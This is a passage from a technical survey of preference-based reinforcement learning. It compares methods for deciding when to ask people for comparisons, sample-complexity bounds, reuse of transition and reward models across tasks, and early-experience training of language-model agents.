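$$(\phi^0-\phi^1)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\phi^0-\phi^1)$$

where $\phi^0$ and $\phi^1$ are the predicted features of the two policies. The matrix $\Sigma$ starts as a multiple of the identity matrix and grows with every chosen pair, in the direction in which that pair differs. Say the features are how far a robot walks and how high it jumps. One pair of policies differs by 3 in distance, and another differs by 2 in height. If $\Sigma$ starts as the identity, the pairs score 9 and 4, so the program picks the first. A second pair like it would then score only 0.9, so the program picks the jumping pair next.

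None of this depends on anyone's answers. The program can fix every question before anyone answers, many people can answer in parallel, and the same trajectories can serve other rewards based on the same features. But questions fixed in advance can't adapt to earlier answers. In the corridor, four error-free answers identified the wanted cell because each question depended on the answer before it. With fixed questions, the program would need all ten comparisons of neighbouring cells. An agent can also explore first and then choose its questions one at a time, so the extra questions come from asking in one batch rather than from exploring first.

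The theorem makes three assumptions. The reward must be a weighted sum of $d$ known features, people must answer according to the Bradley-Terry formula, and the transition model must be accurate on average under every policy. The final policy is then within $\epsilon$ of the best with high probability, if the number of answers is at least about

$$N = \frac{\lambda\,\kappa^2 B^2 R^2 H^4 d^2}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad \lambda \ge 4HR^2$$

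Here $R$ and $B$ limit the size of the features and weights, and $\kappa$ measures how little an answer reveals when one trajectory is much better than the other. The formula does not include the number of states or actions. These affect only how long the agent must explore, and exploration needs no human supervision.

The formula is useful for showing which quantities matter and for comparing this guarantee with others, but it is useless for estimating how many answers to collect. With 10 features, 10 steps, $R$ and $B$ equal to 1, total rewards of at most 1 and $\epsilon$ equal to 0.1, it gives about 100 billion answers, while the simulated robots of 2017 needed 700.

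### Where the saving in answers comes from

Zhan and colleagues compare REGIME with a 2021 method by Aldo Pacchiano and colleagues, which asks for an answer after every pair of trajectories. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) offers a third option, a program called P2R that sits between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and the person. P2R keeps every reward function that still fits the person's answers. When the algorithm requests the reward for a trajectory, P2R checks whether these functions roughly agree on it. If they do, P2R supplies the reward itself. Otherwise it asks the person to compare the trajectory with a fixed one from a random policy.

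The table leaves out $H$, $R$, $B$, constants and logarithms. The example has 1,000 states, 10 actions, 10 features and $\kappa = 5$, and every entry still has to be divided by $\epsilon^2$:

| Method | Runs | Answers | Example: runs | Example: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask after every pair | $S^2Ad+\kappa^2d^2$ | $S^2Ad+\kappa^2d^2$ | 100 million | 100 million |
| Explore first (REGIME) | $S^2Ad+\kappa^2d^2$ | $\kappa^2d^2$ | 100 million | 2,500 |
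| Ask when unsure (P2R) | $SA$ | $\kappa^2d^2$ | 10,000 | 2,500 |

Exploring first requires far fewer human answers than asking after every pair. But P2R needs about as few answers as REGIME and far fewer runs, even though it asks while the agent is still learning. The reduction in answers therefore comes from not asking people about things the agent can learn only from the environment. An agent can do this by exploring first or by skipping questions whose answers it can already predict.

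The saving also depends on having few features. If every state-action pair has its own weight, then $d = SA$, and the term that REGIME removes is only $S/\kappa^2$ times the one that remains. With 11 states and $\kappa = 5$, the removed term is 0.44 times the remaining one.

Wang and colleagues object that learning the whole reward function first requires solving an exploration problem at least as hard as reinforcement learning, unless good data already exist. For a single task, this wastes effort on states that the person's first few answers would have ruled out. Exploring first compares better when there are several tasks, because P2R's data concentrate on what one person wanted. If each new task needs $SA$ runs and exploring for all rewards needs $S^2A$, exploring first uses fewer runs after about $S$ tasks. If the possible rewards are limited, it could use fewer after only a few tasks.

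P2R is also awkward for people. It repeats each question many times and averages the answers, assuming the mistakes are independent, but a person who sees the same two clips again will probably give the same answer. In the example above, with accuracy set to 0.1, it would repeat one question more than 100,000 times. Every comparison also involves the same random trajectory, the kind of behaviour that exploration was supposed to spare people from watching.

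### When runs cost as much as answers

*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves bounds for a method that alternates between exploring and asking a person to compare results. The method works backwards from the last step of the episode. For each state, the agent learns to get there, tries one action, and then follows the best policy found so far. On its next visit, it tries a different action. The person compares the two results, and a duelling bandit algorithm decides which actions to compare next.

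One version of the method stops asking about a state once it has reached a set accuracy, while another asks at every opportunity. With 100 states, 10 steps per episode and $\epsilon$ at 0.1, the main terms of the bounds imply that the first version needs a tenth as many answers but 100 times as many steps. So even within one method, asking more questions can reduce the exploration needed.

Xu and colleagues also describe a two-phase variant, in which the agent learns to reach every state before it asks for any preferences. Its guarantee matches that of the second version except for slightly better logarithmic factors. This is the most direct theoretical comparison of the two orders, and it shows almost no difference. The simulations in the main paper used the alternating method, on a 16-cell grid and a random environment with 20 states.

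Asking for preferences late is most wasteful when runs are hard to obtain. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, assume that a run is as hard to obtain as an answer, as it might be when a robot works with people whose reactions nobody can simulate. Their program keeps probability distributions over the transitions and rewards. In each round, it samples two models of the transitions and rewards from these distributions and computes the best policy for each. The agent runs both policies, a person says which result was better, and the program updates both distributions.

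Every run therefore produces an answer as well as transitions. The goal is also different, because the method tries to keep total regret low, and every poor run adds to that total. An exploration phase would do badly on that measure, since the agent doesn't try to satisfy anyone's preferences until the phase ends. But the guarantee of Novoseller and colleagues holds only as the amount of data approaches infinity. Xu and colleagues warn that the time needed to approach that limit could grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

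Learning both things together can also fail if the program chooses the wrong comparisons. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, proved that existing methods that choose comparisons optimistically can keep choosing ones that don't settle the important differences in reward, so that regret grows at a constant rate for an exponentially long time. Their method targets the differences that matter most for improving the policy. With one choice of settings, its regret after $T$ rounds grows like $T^{2/3}$.

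*UBP2* also favours pairs with high predicted reward and high uncertainty, yet it did well on robot-arm tasks. Good results on those tasks don't contradict a worst-case proof, and Li and Yan derived the guarantee for their own method in a bandit model, where the agent has no environment to explore. In an intermediate approach by Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, the learner explores with randomised estimates of the reward, selects informative pairs, and updates only occasionally so that people don't have to answer continually.

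### Small worlds and well-behaved people

The basic bounds are already too large to be practical for the six-jointed arm with a million states. With 10 actions, 10 steps per episode and $\epsilon = 0.1$, $H^2S^2A/\epsilon^2$ is $10^{17}$ episodes, while PEBBLE explored for 10,000 steps.

Theorists remove the dependence on the number of states by assuming that the environment is linear, meaning that each state-action pair has $d$ known features and the probability of every next state is a weighted sum of them. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) gives an exploration method that rewards the agent for uncertainty about the features. It needs on the order of $d^3H^6/\epsilon^2$ episodes, regardless of the number of states. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) makes the stronger claim in its title for linear environments, but the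 factor of $S$ remains for environments described only by a list of states. Zhan and colleagues also extend REGIME to linear environments, again without dependence on the number of states.

But someone has to supply the features, and few real robots have a short list of features that predicts everything they might do. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies more flexible models, which predict from similar past cases. It describes existing theory for such models and for deep networks as incomplete. One earlier bound it lists on the number of episodes grows like $(H^3/\epsilon)^{2+2/(p-1)}$, where $p$ is larger for smoother functions. With $p = 3$, halving $\epsilon$ multiplies this bound by 8, compared with 4 for the bounds for small worlds.

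The theorems also bound the number of runs and answers, but not the computing time. REGIME searches over all pairs of policies, and even the corridor has $2^{110}$ policies if the agent can act differently in each cell at each step.

The assumptions about people may be harder to satisfy. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a person picks the worse trajectory about once in 8,100 comparisons if the true difference in total reward is 9, and about once in 22,000 if it is 10. The program would need tens of thousands of answers to tell these cases apart. That is why $\kappa$ grows exponentially with the largest possible total reward. By Zhan and colleagues' definition, $\kappa$ is about 5 if totals stay below 1, and about 22,000 if they can reach 10. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) addresses this problem.

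Zhan and colleagues suggest asking people to compare two actions in the same state instead. Then only the reward lost through a single wrong action matters, and that is often small. However, the person must judge each action by what would happen if the agent behaved perfectly afterwards. This requires knowing how the environment works, and the agent can't pass on what it learned by exploring.

More data can't correct a wrong model of how people choose. Suppose one policy earns 1 in a tenth of its runs and 0 otherwise, and another always earns 0.01. The first earns ten times as much on average. A person who compares one run of each without error will prefer the second policy 90% of the time. A person whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry model will prefer the first 52% of the time, because they choose almost at random when the rewards differ by 0.01 and usually choose correctly when they differ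 by 0.99. Wang and colleagues prove that if the rule that turns reward differences into choices is unknown, it may be impossible to identify the best policy, even when there are only two candidate rules.

Ordinary carelessness in answering comparisons can make the program choose the worse option. Suppose a person reverses one answer in ten at random, but the program assumes pure Bradley-Terry choices. It will then estimate a true difference of 5 as 2.1 and a true difference of 1 as 0.8. If it learns the value of each outcome from separate comparisons, it will choose three benefits worth 1 each, which it values at 2.3 in total, over one benefit worth 5, which it values at 2.1.

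## Using one model for a sequence of tasks

Exploring for every possible reward can be worthwhile if people later want the agent to do other tasks in the same environment, because it doesn't have to explore again. Akrour and colleagues planned with transition models in 2013 and 2014 but didn't test one model on a series of tasks. Later researchers did, using numerical rewards instead of a person's answers.

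### What stays true when the task changes

A transition model describes the environment, and a reward model describes what the person wants. When the person sets a new task, the reward model has to change, but the transition model is still correct. A policy depends on both the environment and the task, as does a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow each action. A new task can therefore make either one wrong even though the environment is the same.

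Suppose the agent in the eleven-cell corridor is in cell 4 with three steps left, and its reward is minus its final distance from the wanted cell. If the person wants cell 7, going right is worth 0 and going left is worth −2. If the person wants cell 1, the two values are swapped. But going right leads from cell 4 to cell 5 in both tasks.

Suppose the person wants cell 7 today, cell 4 tomorrow and cell 1 the day after. Identifying each cell by halving the possibilities takes four comparisons, or 12 in all. The agent explores once, for 45 steps, whereas three separate exploration phases would take 135. The person still has to answer all 12 comparisons, because knowing one goal doesn't help the agent identify the next.

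The environment can change too. The agent has stored 20 transitions, one for each of the two actions in cells 0 to 9. It has none for cell 10, because its ten-step run is over when it gets there. If someone blocks cell 5, so that an agent trying to enter it stays where it is, the damage to the agent's stored knowledge is uneven:

| Stored knowledge | After the change |
|---|---|
| "Right" in cell 4 and "left" in cell 6 both lead to cell 5 | False |
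| The effects of both actions in cell 5 | Useless, because the agent can't get in |
| The other 16 of the 20 transitions | True, but 7 of them are beyond the block |
| The policies for cells 1 and 4 | Still work |
| The policy for cell 7 | Ends in cell 4 |
| The person's answers | True, unless the block changes what the person wants |

An agent that knows the corridor is deterministic can correct its model after one failed step. A model based on averages takes longer to correct. If "right" has led from cell 4 to cell 5 in all 20 tries, the agent needs 20 failures before its estimate of the move's chance of working falls to 50%.

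The opposite change is harder for the agent to notice. If cell 5 was blocked during exploration and someone later clears it, the model still predicts that it is blocked. The agent therefore plans no routes through the cell and never sees evidence that the model is wrong. To discover the change, it would have to recheck what it learned earlier from time to time.

### Dividing the cost among tasks

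Suppose exploring costs $E$, each task then costs $a$ in steps and answers, and a task without prior exploration costs $b$. For $n$ tasks, exploring first is cheaper if

$$E + na < nb, \quad \text{or} \quad n > \frac{E}{b-a}$$

If exploration has a one-time cost $E$ of \$30, each task costs $a$ = \$10 after exploration, and each task costs $b$ = \$25 without it, then one task costs \$40 in total with exploration and \$25 without. Two tasks cost \$50 either way, and exploring first is cheaper for three or more. If $a$ isn't smaller than $b$, exploring first is never cheaper, however many tasks there are.

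The calculation assumes that the model stays valid. If the agent must explore again with probability $p$ after each task because the environment has changed too much, the long-run average per task is $pE + a$. In the example, exploring first is then worthwhile only if the agent must explore again after fewer than half of the tasks.

The person's answers are part of $a$, so adding tasks doesn't reduce the effort they require per task. After many tasks, the exploration phase adds almost nothing to the average effort per task, and the answers may account for most of the remaining effort.

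### Exploring where the predictors disagree

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, tested this kind of reuse with camera images. Their method, Plan2Explore, repeats four steps during the exploration phase:

1. The program trains a transition model on the stored images. The model compresses each image into a short list of numbers and predicts how actions change the list.
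2. It trains five small networks to predict the code of the next image. They start from different random settings and see the data in different orders.
3. It trains an exploration policy inside the transition model, without moving the robot. The intrinsic reward is the disagreement between the five networks.
4. The robot follows this policy in the real environment, and the program stores the results.

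The disagreement for an action $a$ in state $s$ is the variance of the predictions:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\mu_k - \bar\mu\right)^2$$

where $K$ is 5, $\mu_k$ is one network's prediction and $\bar\mu$ is the average. For the screen with random brightness, the networks might at first predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which gives a disagreement of 0.10. After enough examples they all predict 0.5, so the disagreement is zero and the agent has no reason to stay at the screen.

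Because the exploration policy learns inside the model, it can pass through familiar states to reach uncertain ones, which IAC and R-IAC couldn't do. A version that looked only one step ahead averaged 259 points after further practice on eight tasks, compared with 644 for the full method.

When a task arrives, the program applies its reward function to the stored images, learns to predict the reward, and trains a new policy inside the model. Sekar and colleagues compared the results with Dreamer, an agent that learns in the same way but received the task's reward from the start. The tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies, where the maximum score is 1,000:

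| Data collected by | 20 tasks: 3.5 million steps, no practice | 8 tasks: 1 million steps, then 150,000 of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer, with the task's reward throughout | 695 | 700 |
| Plan2Explore | 564 | 644 |
| Seeking prediction error | 489 | 538 |
| Random actions | 342 | 155 |

Plan2Explore reached 81% of Dreamer's average without any practice and 92% with a little practice, but results varied widely between tasks. Without practice, Plan2Explore scored 433 at making a one-legged robot hop, compared with Dreamer's 337, but only 183 at making a four-legged robot walk, compared with Dreamer's 921. In three tasks with a robot finger, random actions collected more useful data than Plan2Explore did. Each result comes from only three runs.

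The clearest test of reuse involved a two-legged running robot called the cheetah. Plan2Explore used one model to learn to run forwards, run backwards, flip forwards and flip backwards, and it did well at all four. When Dreamer collected data only while learning to run forwards, its model was little better for the other three tasks, even running backwards, than one built from random actions. A transition model is not specific to any task in principle, but its training data may cover only what one task required.

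In the test with practice, Plan2Explore and the separately trained agent each used 1.15 million steps for a single task. For four tasks in one environment, Plan2Explore would need 1.6 million steps and separately trained agents would need 4.6 million in total, but Plan2Explore's scores are somewhat lower.

### Keeping the policy or keeping the model

*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, which tests how well exploration prepares an agent for several tasks. It has three simulated bodies with four tasks each. A two-legged robot has to stand, walk, run and flip, a four-legged robot has to stand, walk, run and jump, and a robot arm has to reach four different places. The agent explores for up to 2 million steps without a task, then gets 100,000 steps to learn each task from its numerical reward. A score of 100% means the agent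 performs as well as one trained on that task alone for 2 million steps.

None of the eight exploration methods tested came close to 100% on most tasks. The best reached 40% to 70%. When the agent received joint positions and speeds instead of images, starting from random settings often worked about as well as exploring first. In 9 of 18 comparisons, exploring for longer didn't help or made the results worse.

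Extending the exploration phase from 100,000 to 2 million steps could help one method and hurt another. On four-legged walking, an agent with MoP-RL's novelty bonus improved from 229, no better than an untrained agent, to 826. On one of the reaching tasks, a skill-learning method's score fell from 156 to 96.

These agents kept the wrong information for a sequence of tasks. The program carried over the policy, the value network and, for images, the network that compresses them. The policy and value network had been trained for novelty or distinct skills, which the task might not reward. The program deleted the stored transitions before each task, and most methods had no transition model to keep.

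Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, kept a transition model instead. Their comparison of average scores from images separates the effect of the model from that of exploration:

| | No exploration phase | Exploration by disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| No transition model | 17.7% | 39.0% |
| Transition model | 28.2% | 76.6% |

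Exploration added 21 points for agents without a transition model and 48 for agents with one. The agents differed in other ways too, but we would expect this result if knowledge of the environment carries over better than a policy does.

The best version scored 93.6%. For every task, it kept the model and discarded the value network, which PEBBLE also resets when the questions start. It kept the exploration policy for walking and running, where rewards come often, but not for reaching, where a policy that tends to move far away could make the arm miss its target. It also used a different exploration reward and combined its learned policy with planning.

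In this benchmark, four tasks for one body take 2.4 million steps with a shared exploration phase, compared with 8 million for four separately trained agents. For a single task, the exploration phase increases the total slightly, from 2 million steps to 2.1 million.

### Putting a person's answers in place of the reward

In all three studies, the program gave the agent a numerical reward, which is much more information than people provide. In the longer Plan2Explore test, each action lasted two steps, so the agent had about 1.75 million stored states, and the reward function could label all of them correctly without human effort. A preference learner with 700 answers would have to estimate those labels. The planner could then exploit mistakes in the reward model as well as in the transition model.

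The results therefore support reusing a transition model, but they don't show how many answers people would have to give for each new task. A direct test would let an agent explore once, have people teach it several tasks by comparison, and check whether it needs fewer answers than an agent that starts afresh for each task. It should also include agents that collect data while learning the first task, since they could reuse that data for later tasks. Such a test would check the claim Liu and colleagues used to justify MoP-RL's long exploration phase, that it is valuable to many users.

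In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) tried PEBBLE's unsupervised exploration on robot-arm tasks and found that it didn't help much, so they left it out of every method they compared. Their explanation is that a walking robot can quickly visit many of the states that matter, while an arm has to reach a particular object and then manipulate it.

### Reward models from related tasks

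Hejna and Sadigh reduced the number of answers by reusing knowledge about rewards instead. Opening a window, a drawer or a door requires the robot to reach for a handle and pull or push it. A reward model trained on some of these tasks should need fewer answers to learn another.

The program looks for starting weights $\psi$ that a small amount of training can adapt to any of the earlier tasks:

$$\min_\psi \sum_i L_i\bigl(\psi - \alpha \nabla L_i(\psi)\bigr)$$

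Here $L_i$ is the loss on the comparisons for task $i$, and the expression in brackets gives the weights after one training step of size $\alpha$. The program scores the starting weights by how well they work after this step, so they need not suit any one task beforehand. Whenever the person answers new questions, the program goes back to the starting weights and adapts them to all the answers so far. Continuing from the previously adapted weights gave worse results.

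After training on ten arm tasks, the method solved almost all of six new ones with 2,500 answers per task, a twentieth of the 50,000 that PEBBLE had used. But the earlier training used 25 variations of each of the ten tasks and 6,000 comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million in total. A program produced these answers from known reward functions. People would have needed 1,250 to 2,080 hours to give them, at three to five seconds each. The method saves 47,500 answers per new task, so it would take 32 new tasks to save as many answers as the earlier training used.

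A person familiar with preference learning taught four simulated tasks. The arm never learned to close a window with PEBBLE, but it did with the adapted reward model. The arm tasks also produced clearer questions, probably because the reward model already led the robot to touch objects. This is one of the benefits people expect from an exploration phase. In a reaching task on a real arm, the average distance from the target was about 6 centimetres with the adapted model and 10 to 13 with PEBBLE, but neither met the researchers' standard of 2.5 centimetres.

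A reward model can remain useful after changes that make a transition model inaccurate. Hejna and Sadigh's tasks involved different objects, which moved differently, but knowing that a robot should reach for the handle still helped. Such knowledge helps less when the new task is unlike the earlier ones, and Hejna and Sadigh expect starting from scratch to be better in that case. The agent may also have to return to an old task, so *FLoRA* (2025) adapts a reward model to new preferences while trying to preserve what it learned about the original task.

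The two kinds of reuse could complement each other, since a transition model saves steps and an adaptable reward model saves answers.

### A policy for a new reward without planning

With a transition model, the agent still has to plan or train a policy for each task. Another approach does most of that work in advance by storing how often the agent will visit each state in the long run. Let $M^\pi$ be the table of expected future visits under policy $\pi$, where later visits count for less. For any reward $R$, the value of each action is then

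$$Q^\pi = M^\pi R$$

Suppose an action leads to two visits to the kitchen and one to the hall. The action is worth 2 if only the kitchen gives a reward, of 1 per visit, and 3 if only the hall does, of 3 per visit. Successor features, which André Barreto and colleagues developed in 2017 from an idea of Peter Dayan's, store expected totals of chosen features instead of expected visits to every state. If the reward is a weighted sum of those features, new values can be calculated immediately when the weights change.

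This only evaluates a policy that the agent already has. Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced forward-backward representations in 2021 to supply a suitable policy as well. As *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) explains, the program learns a whole family of policies $\pi_z$, one for each list of $d$ numbers $z$, and splits each table of visits into two smaller parts, $M^{\pi_z} = F_z^\top B$. The part $B$ turns a reward into a task code:

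$$z = \text{average of } r(s)\,B(s) \text{ over stored states}$$

The agent then takes the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$.

Suppose an agent has stored three states, with codes (1, 0) for the door, (0, 1) for the window and (1, 1) for the shelf. A reward of 1 at the door gives $z = (0.33, 0)$. If $F$ is (3, 1) for going left and (1, 3) for going right, left scores 1.0 and right scores 0.33. If the reward moves to the window, $z$ becomes (0, 0.33) and right scores higher. (In a real system, $F$ would also change with $z$.) The agent doesn't need to plan, but the compression loses information. A reward of 1 at the shelf gives the same $z$ as rewards of 1 at both the door and the window, so the agent behaves identically in the two tasks.

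*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that forward-backward representations work better than methods based on successor features across a wider range of settings. These representations still depend on what the agent saw while exploring. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that training on a fixed dataset can produce errors for actions outside it. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the training only "pseudo reward-free" because the agent has to train on task codes before it receives any real task.

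A change to the environment also invalidates more stored visits than stored transitions. Blocking cell 5 makes two stored transitions in the corridor wrong, but for a policy that always walks right, it makes the predicted visits from cells 0 to 4 wrong, because they all included walking through cell 5.

These models are attractive for preference learning because they represent a task as only $d$ numbers, which a program might estimate from few answers. According to *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), the usual method fits them to numerical rewards for sampled states. The paper also describes a method that chooses $z$ optimistically from a confidence set, much as UCB1 chooses an arm. It cites work by Yang and colleagues on preference-based reinforcement learning with such models.

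### Language-model agents that try actions before any reward

A language-model agent uses a large language model to choose actions, such as clicking a button on a web page. Many websites give no reliable sign of success. For example, a page may accept a form without showing whether every field was filled in correctly. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore trained such agents on the consequences of their own actions, without rewards.

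At each state in an expert demonstration, the agent also tries several actions of its own, and the program records what happens, for example the error message after an invalid date. The agent's language model learns from these records in two ways. In implicit world modelling, it learns to predict the text of the next state and then trains on the expert's actions. In self-reflection, it writes an explanation of why the expert's action led to a better result than its own, then trains on both the explanation and the expert's action.

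In tests of three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in eight environments, both methods beat plain imitation of the experts in every case. World modelling raised success rates by 0.9 to 18.4 percentage points, with the largest gain in a simulated web shop, from 41.8% to 60.2%. On a harder set of web tasks, the best agents still succeeded only 8.5% of the time.

The researchers then gave the agents rewards in three of the environments and trained them further with reinforcement learning. After the same number of training steps, agents that had learned from their own actions performed better than those that had only imitated experts. This is the closest parallel to an exploration phase in robotics, because experience without rewards helped the agents learn from rewards later.

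But the agent doesn't explore without a task. The demonstrations already show it what to do, and it only tries alternatives along the expert's route. A state that no expert came near may stay unknown, whereas Plan2Explore would look for it. The language model also starts out knowing a lot about shops and web pages, and its predictions only shape its policy and aren't used to plan. If the shop changed its pages, nobody could replace the transition model separately, because the same weights store the dynamics and the policy.

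The later rewards came from automatic checks, not human preferences. Zhang and colleagues also tried training directly on pairs in which the expert's action counted as preferred and the agent's own as rejected. In the web shop, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 53.1%, but its training soon collapsed. World modelling reached 58.6% and imitation 47.3%. Each pair recorded only which action was better, while the world-modelling agent also learned what the rejected action had done.
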